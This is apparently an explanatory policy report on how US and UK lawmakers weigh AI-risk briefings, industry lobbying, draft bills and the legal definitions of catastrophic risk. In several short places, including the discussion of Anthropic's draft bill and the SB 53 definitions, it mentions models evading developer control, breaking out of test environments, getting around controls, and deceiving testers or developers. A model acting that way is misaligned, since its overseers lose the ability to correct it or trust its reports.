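On 14 September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how the administration was testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* in The Straits Times.

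There seems to be no public report of whether the briefing took place. Classified briefings can happen without public reports, so the lack of one doesn't show that the administration refused.

Secrecy is easier to justify for these subjects than for Hinton's warnings. An official who explained in a public session which weaknesses an AI model had found in the power grid would help attackers. The government also has information that outside experts lack, such as the results of its own tests.

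Classified access does not guarantee useful answers. In September 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee held a classified briefing on defence strategy, a subject unrelated to AI, with the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said members left with more questions than they had brought. Jim Banks, another Republican, said Colby had answered all his questions. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* also reports that the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, declined to discuss a classified session when asked whether he was satisfied, and voters had no way to tell which senator's account was accurate.

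### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She reached many of them by writing to people she had never met and following up relentlessly. Meetings lasted about 45 minutes.

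By her account, if she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to make the case alone. She therefore began with a one-sentence public statement from 2023, in which leading AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She handed over the list of signatories and watched the parliamentarian read the names, which included Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Bill Gates. She then explained why such people were worried.

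Some parliamentarians replied that technology executives were hyping their products to attract investors. García Martínez answered that scientists such as Hinton had also signed, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She also brought newspaper articles, examples from bridge building and drug testing, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

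A lawmaker without technical training can reasonably give weight to a list like that. The names show that well-informed people take the danger seriously, and because company heads are among them, the warning is harder to dismiss as an attack on the industry. But the 2023 statement gave no probability or date, and it proposed no law, so a person could sign it and oppose the regulation that ControlAI wanted. A member impressed by the names still has to ask what the signatories think of that regulation.

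The pitch was also deliberately light on detail. García Martínez advised other campaigners to avoid dense technical detail, because parliamentarians need an argument they can remember and repeat. One line she recommends is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data rather than write its abilities line by line. This is a fair short description, but a legislator can't learn from it how often trained systems behave dangerously.

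Her handling of one objection shows the difference between informing and persuading. Some parliamentarians doubted that governments could manage AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She recommended turning the objection into a reason to act now, since nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. The reply is sensible, but it doesn't address their doubt about whether regulation would work.

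One in three of the lawmakers she met backed the campaign publicly. She took this more seriously than their compliments, because lawmakers are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

### Later results, and an assessment from close by

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 supporters in UK legislatures, 93 at Westminster and 32 elsewhere. The figure appears in an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Both belonged to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff had helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed this, but the assessment is not independent, and most of its figures on the campaign came from ControlAI.

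The assessors reported more than 160 meetings and a success rate of about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the cause. These figures don't easily account for all 125 signatures. If there were 160 such politicians, 48.5% would be about 78 signatures, nearly 50 too few. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began, and a meeting may have included several people, but the assessors credited emails from the public with only about 5–10 supporters. The 48.5% rate also isn't evidence that the pitch had improved since 2025, because García Martínez's rate of one in three covered everyone she had met.

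lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, with about three full-time staff on the work. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But the campaigns asked for different things, and the assessors picked well-known and fairly successful ones. A comparison of this kind can show that 125 signatures is a lot for a small team. It can't show what they are worth. The Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth began in 2005, gathered 412 MPs' signatures, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

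The wording of ControlAI's statement also makes a signature weak evidence that the signer thinks extinction is likely. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees with them. It warns directly that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to keep a commitment it has already made. The assessors rated the request as demanding, and for some signers it probably was.

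Some signers also acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported ControlAI, had drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including superintelligence.

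Any MP can table an amendment. The House of Commons had not yet considered this one when the assessment appeared in May 2026. Most of the people ControlAI recruited were backbenchers, who do not control the government's bills. According to lgonza, public records listed about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister, and at least 530 between ministers and AI companies or their allies.

ControlAI also briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. In Canada, one person met 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The assessors had not yet compared these efforts with other campaigns.

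### From signatures to influence

Nobody knows how many of the 125 would have supported similar rules without a briefing. ControlAI had no randomly chosen control group of parliamentarians it did not approach. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The people who gave the briefings also reported the results.

Even so, the meetings probably produced many of the signatures. Before the campaign began, the assessors knew of only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. More than a hundred British politicians are unlikely to have signed one without being asked. It is unclear whether the signers changed their minds or were already sympathetic, and whether they will vote differently.

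A group that relies on cold emails could test some of this. It could invite a random half of the legislators on its list in the spring and the rest in the autumn, then compare how the two halves spoke about AI over the summer. The comparison would have to include legislators who declined a meeting, since leaving them out would bring back the problem of self-selection.

Before the survey of state legislators described earlier, two of its three researchers, Schiff and Schiff, ran a field experiment in which they sent messages about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and varied the content at random. They registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over a basic message, and a narrative raised it by 34%.

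Offices were randomly assigned a message, so the keenest ones were unlikely to all end up in one group. That makes the result much stronger evidence than ControlAI's figures on whether content affects attention. But Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar, not votes, bills or changes of opinion. The percentages are also relative, so if 100 offices out of 1,000 would have clicked anyway, a 28% increase means 128. Emailing an office in Ohio is also very different from holding a 45-minute meeting at Westminster, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed.

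The two increases were similar, and stories did at least as well as expert information, so a lawmaker's interest is a poor guide to how much evidence a briefing contained. A lawmaker gripped by an account of an AI system that lied to its testers may have learned something important, or may have heard a good story about a rare event.

### A procedure for staff

A staffer who has an hour or two to spend on a briefing can work through five steps.

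1. **Find out who pays and who arranged it.** Ask before the meeting, and ask what the speaker wants the member to do afterwards. Money is only one kind of interest. A professor may help to run a campaign, a former employee may still own shares, and an official may be defending the administration's record. Put the answers at the top of the member's notes.

2. **Ask what is missing.** One way is to ask the speaker for the best argument on the other side and see whether it comes out fairly. Ask a company how often the task failed before the demonstration, and a government official which tests the government did not run. With campaigners, ask which of the experts they cite support the proposed law.

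3. **Sort the claims by how someone could check them.** A claim about a past event needs a document. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had published the investigation that Cotra worked on, so a staffer could compare what she told senators with the written findings. For a claim about what a model can do, ask whether an outside evaluator has repeated the test. Some claims need only a look at existing law, such as Tegmark's remark at an earlier event that AI is less regulated than sandwiches. Nobody can check a forecast on the day, but a staffer can write it down with its date. Hinton's "maybe a year" will be easier to judge in late 2027.

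4. **Choose the next person to hear.** Look for someone who disagrees on the point that would change the member's vote, or who saw the events from another side. After Sanders's session, that could have been an OpenAI engineer, someone from Hugging Face who dealt with the break-in, or a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A House subcommittee got some of this disagreement into one room on 16 April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". "I don't think it's going to kill us," replied Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, though he also wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

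5. **Put what you can on the public record.** Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August 2026 for an unclassified reply about its limits on access to AI models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That wording makes officials separate what is secret from what is only awkward. After a private session with outside experts, an office can send written questions and publish the answers, or invite the same people to speak in public. Sanders had livestreamed a 75-minute panel with Tegmark and three other researchers that April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported. All four thought the prominent warnings were not overstated, so the public session was no more balanced, but viewers could hear the claims for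 themselves. Members may still want some time in private, since García Martínez found that they valued a place to ask "silly questions".

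## Weighing what the AI industry says and wants

AI companies often see proposed rules before the public does. In September 2026, AI labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate aides feedback on an unreleased safety bill, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the White House edits to its draft framework for frontier models, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not say what was in it.

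Lawmakers have good reasons to consult AI companies. The companies know how their models behave and which tests are practical, and officials who never asked them would probably write some unworkable rules. But the companies also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from what lawmakers decide.

### Lobbying, elections and public warnings

US companies must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was the highest that company had reported. The three add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition from the tax code while the other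 two used the one in the lobbying law.

These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), citing The Verge. But the newer companies are catching up quickly. Anthropic spent only slightly more than $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed a total of 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or about one for every two members of Congress.

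Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a topic listed in a lobbying filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a measure, and that spending doesn't show that the company got what it wanted. OpenAI's filing, for example, mentions antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could let companies warn one another about a dangerous flaw, or it could let them coordinate in ways that hurt customers. Josh Hawley expects companies to use it to hurt customers and has said "no" to any exemption.

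AI industry donors funded both sides of the fight over regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites lower totals from CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October, with about $34 million for Leading the Future's network and $39 million for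 groups that favour stronger safeguards.

At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two sides opposed each other directly in a June primary in New York over Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 39% to 35%.

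A donor can also back a winner who then disagrees with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But as NDTV Profit notes, opponents of a new law have an easier job than its supporters because they need to stop the bill at only one stage.

Executives also address lawmakers through essays and posts. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared several from July 2026 and found that each offered a different theory of the danger and a different remedy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for open models, which anyone can download and run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on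 chips and on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

Some of these remedies suit the businesses that propose them. Nvidia sells chips that run both open and closed models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models, which rivals can imitate more easily through distillation. An executive can be right about a danger and still prefer the remedy that costs the company least, so lawmakers have reason to judge the danger and the remedy separately.

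### Six Senate hearings, 2023–2024

Testimony is easier to study than lobbying because committees publish transcripts and recordings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages into themes and identified three prominent beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values against rivals such as China.

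Leach argues that each belief favours light regulation. If the benefits are vast, present harms seem acceptable. If nobody can stop AI, proposing a pause is pointless. If China has strict rules, American legislators will be wary of adopting them. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of Deep Media, warned senators against China's "state-driven" approach and contrasted it with America's "market-driven" one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, not of the technology itself.

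Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's case, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable but so fragile that regulation might ruin it. The companies could answer that AI development is unstoppable worldwide, but that one country could easily lose its share of it.

The study's most useful argument for a lawmaker is that senators dropped the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said he hoped OpenAI's tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

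Leach's other main example is weaker. Dick Durbin spoke of AI's "positive potential" and said drug companies "could use" it to find new treatments, so he kept much of the qualification. Leach does not count how often senators dropped or kept caveats. Two readers could do that independently from the transcripts to show whether Blumenthal's slip was typical.

The study also does not establish that the beliefs passed from the industry to the senators. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also expressed his worry about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified. Altman and Montgomery were at that hearing and may have influenced both senators, but the quotations do not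 show it.

The boldest claim about benefits came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rather than from a company. He valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Russell had also signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, so a person can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want strict rules.

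Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the numbers in the paper disagree. The methods section gives 21 witnesses, while the findings say that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 people, with these labels:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those labelled simply "tech industry" | 8 | 38% |
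| Also those with a mixed label, such as academia and tech industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

Ten of sixteen is 62.5%, close to the broadest count. But the broadest count includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives", and it is odd to treat him as representing the company he had left. Of the eight witnesses in the narrowest count, three ran smaller companies and spoke about election deepfakes. Only the other five came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those five were a large share of the witnesses at the first three hearings, but not an overwhelming share across all six.

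Leach also started with the firm view that models copy and predict but do not learn, and that AI will never live up to the industry's promises. This affects which beliefs Leach counts as "misunderstandings". By December 2026, frontier models were expertly solving complex problems and writing their own internal code, as AP reported. Curing cancer is still a hope, but a senator who expected a lot from AI in 2023 was less mistaken than Leach implies.

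Leach builds on older work about how companies shape the way officials think, such as Ari Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021), on privacy. Waldman found that in more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, executives presented privacy as a matter of people controlling their own data, which let companies go on collecting it. He also found that the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator, often deferred to industry practice in its guidance. This deference is closer to evidence of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public. Leach doesn't follow the three beliefs into any bill or rule, so the study shows a shared way of talking but not whether it changed anything.

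### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws.

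Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, mainly because it gave the government less power to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. The draft was better than the House bill on auditors' access to information. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests ahead of safety.

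David Sacks made the opposite complaint, that a lower bar for calling a system "frontier" could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian report. A bill can be too weak on the largest developers and also cover too many companies, so criticism from both sides does not prove that the draft was balanced.

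Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft turned ideas the company had promoted publicly for months into legal language, and took its damage threshold from California law. He promised clearer wording on what states could still regulate, another look at the threshold and proposals to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient assessor. Since the summer, the company had also added some stricter terms, which would let a court halt a model that a lab was using only internally and require a lab to report a model that broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems.

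Anthropic had told Congress in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft offers a federal law in exchange for overriding the states, so it does not flatly contradict that position, but the dispute is over whether the law would be strong. Nobody outside a few congressional offices could debate that until the text leaked. Within two days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes. A committee that published the drafts it receives from companies could get the same criticism without a leak.

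### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Senate talks

Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that three senators had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The senators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

In September, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role in blocking models, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Reuters could not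 determine what would count as "reasonable", and the duty's practical effect would depend on that definition.

OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry regulate itself, as Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

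An outsider cannot tell from news summaries whether Anthropic or OpenAI was asking for stricter rules without seeing the line-by-line changes each company requested to the text. The bill that Anthropic was circulating a month later also relied on a federal court and overrode state laws. OpenAI, meanwhile, was publicly asking for mandatory national rules, with testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had noted in July that the two companies had similar prescriptions for federal law and differed more over state law.

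The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). It is unclear how much the companies contributed to the stall. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns of her own, according to Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), and Trump had suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

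### The September accord

Later on 29 September, the heads of six companies agreed to a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. AP lists them as Altman, Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They committed their companies to internal controls, board oversight and external audits, Infobae reported, and Trump called the deal "morally binding". Blumenthal said the companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

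A voluntary promise is useful if people can check it. External auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed, and if the company publishes their findings, journalists and lawmakers can compare them with its behaviour. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when the promise matters most, and the accord does not apply to developers that did not sign it.

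The accord also supports the view that companies and the president can manage the danger together, with little for Congress to do. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, appeared alongside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord may have made Congress's delay easier to defend, but it didn't cause the delay, since Johnson had argued against rushing two weeks earlier and Cruz had already called the Senate talks stuck. AP reported that the accord didn't rule out future regulation, so a company that signed it can still support a law.

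### Questions in New York

Six days later, on 5 October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google answered questions at a public New York City Council hearing. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked executives to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. "I don't know," said Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations. Dwyer added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable, Dugan reported for The Wall Street Journal.

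There is no accepted way to calculate how likely AI is to go badly wrong, so "I don't know" is probably an honest answer. Some insiders guess anyway, without basing their estimates on measurements. AP reported that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Jacob Coxon told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

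If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, as the second half of Dwyer's answer implies, OpenAI should be able to say how it knows the chance is lower, or what it will do until it knows. The Council could have asked about this. It could also have asked for figures that a company can measure, such as how often its agents got around their controls in tests, and for the result that would make the company delay a release.

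The hearing had advantages over both the accord and the private briefing that Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol. Former employees who had become critics spoke at the same event as the companies. Menin could also confront the companies with Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. The reply doesn't specify which bad things OpenAI would accept, but it is on the record, and a later committee can follow up on it.

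### When a company asks for regulation

In November, Amodei proposed much tougher rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

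A developer that thinks AI is dangerous may want a law that restricts it because it may be unable to slow down alone. Its rivals would take its customers and build the same systems anyway. A law that binds every developer solves this problem by restricting its rivals too.

Sacks alleges a different motive. Rules bring fixed costs, such as lawyers, evaluators and paperwork, that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford but a small rival may not. A company can also ask for a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones, and look responsible because it asked for regulation. A company may sincerely fear its own technology and also prefer the version of a rule that hurts its competitors more.

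One way to tell whether a company is sincere about AI risk is to look for positions that hurt its own interests. In May 2025, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. This angered the Trump administration while most technology companies were trying to please it, as Albergotti reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025). A company that only wanted to look responsible could have done so without angering the administration.

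A company's support for a rule it already follows is weaker evidence. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to KQED, Amodei argued that the other large companies could do what Anthropic had already managed while growing and making a profit. That is a fair argument that the law was practical, but it also means the law would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing.

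Lawmakers can also learn from whether an executive's position stays consistent over time. Altman asked senators for regulation in 2023. In May 2025 he told them that some policy was good but that it was "easy for it to go too far", at a hearing where OpenAI and other companies pressed for minimal rules, according to Axios (2025). In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The break-in was a good reason to change his mind. But his earlier shift towards light rules came as opinion in Congress moved the same way, so lawmakers should be cautious about relying on him to keep his present position if opinion there changes again.

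The best evidence would be how a company acts when a stronger version of its own proposal has a chance of passing. Anthropic will face that situation in 2027 if the new Democratic majorities take up something like Amodei's November plan. Sacks's charge will look more plausible if Anthropic's lobbyists then ask for the terms of the October draft, and less plausible if they support giving the government power over training and accept a threshold that covers Anthropic's own models.

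### Four questions about any proposal

Lawmakers can rarely prove a company's motives, but they can read what it proposes. It helps to ask whom or what a proposal exempts, who holds the evidence, who bears the burden of proof and which stronger rule it would displace. Here is how three proposals from the autumn of 2026 compare:

| | Anthropic's October draft | Senate draft under discussion in September | White House accord |
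|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Harms from other causes, such as fraud | Possibly loss of control, since Cruz described a bill on biological and nuclear threats | Companies that did not sign |
| Who holds the evidence | Developers and the evaluators they pay | Developers, and government auditors who could run tests | Developers and their auditors |
| Who has to prove the case | The Commerce Department, before a judge | Developers would have to show reasonable care | Nobody |
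| What it displaces | State rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State laws on certain AI risks | No law |

Exemptions deserve close scrutiny when they cover the products of the company proposing them, but an exemption is not suspicious in itself. SB 53, for example, requires only the largest developers to publish safety protocols, as Amodei pointed out in defending it, and a law that exempts small companies does little to keep them out of the market.

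Control of the evidence matters because an agency can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers could pay evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the result. Even with that safeguard, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. One remedy would be for the department to assign evaluators to companies and charge the companies for the work.

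The burden of proof is harder to judge because each answer has a real drawback. thezvi argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the order in court afterwards, since some mistakes are irreversible. Bullock thinks even people who take safety seriously have a reason to limit that power, because a president could use it against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some experience of this, as the administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Its preference for a judge is therefore self-interested, but there is also a serious argument for it. A legislature could address both concerns by allowing an immediate order that expires within days unless a court renews it.

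A federal bill can improve on existing federal law and still leave the public with less protection, if it cancels more protection in the states than it adds. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state AI laws. Staff can check for this by asking the bill's supporters to list every state provision it would cancel next to the federal duty that would replace it.

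## Defining severity in the text of a law

### From a fear to a legal test

In September 2026 Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that AI products might "crash a hospital ER". That description is too vague for a company to know what it must prevent, or for a court to decide whether the company failed. The drafter of a law has to decide what kind of harm counts, how many people must be hurt or how much money must be lost, and whether several small events can add up to a large one. The drafter also has to decide how much the AI model must have contributed, and whether an attack that the hospital stopped in time counts.

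California's SB 53 answers most of these questions in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

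- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 puts a number on the size of the harm but not on its likelihood. It describes likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material", and defines neither word. One lawyer may think a 1% chance of disaster is material, while another may think it is too small to matter. Politicians' warnings often leave out a number for likelihood too.

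SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event, so a developer has to plan for the danger before anyone is hurt. An attack that injures ten people can also be evidence of a risk to thousands.

### How the definitions compare

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk; serious incident |
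| Kinds of harm | Mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model with little oversight, other harms as grave | The three in the list above | The same, plus help with cyber weapons | Systemic risk: health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Serious incident: one death, or serious harm to one person's health |
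| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion, to property | More than $1 billion, to property other than share values | Serious incident: "serious harm" to property or the environment |
| One event or several | Could be a series of cyberattacks | Single incident | Single incident | Systemic risk has no such limit |
| The model's part | Caused or materially enabled the harm | Materially contributed | Materially contributed | Serious incident: led to the harm directly or indirectly |
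| Near misses | Counted if they clearly raised the risk of critical harm | Only if a model deceived its developer | Theft of a model, loss of control, deception | Not counted |
| Training operations | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |

New York's RAISE Act now defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state will start enforcing it in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed had a threshold of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also counted near misses, since a "safety incident" included any event that gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, according to the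 law firm Willkie (2025). The amendment therefore roughly halved the number of casualties needed, but narrowed the set of events that a company has to report.

In June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the laws in California and New York with Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature. The three measures had closely matching definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk, including the words "single incident". They generally counted an event as a critical safety incident only if it caused actual harm, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer.

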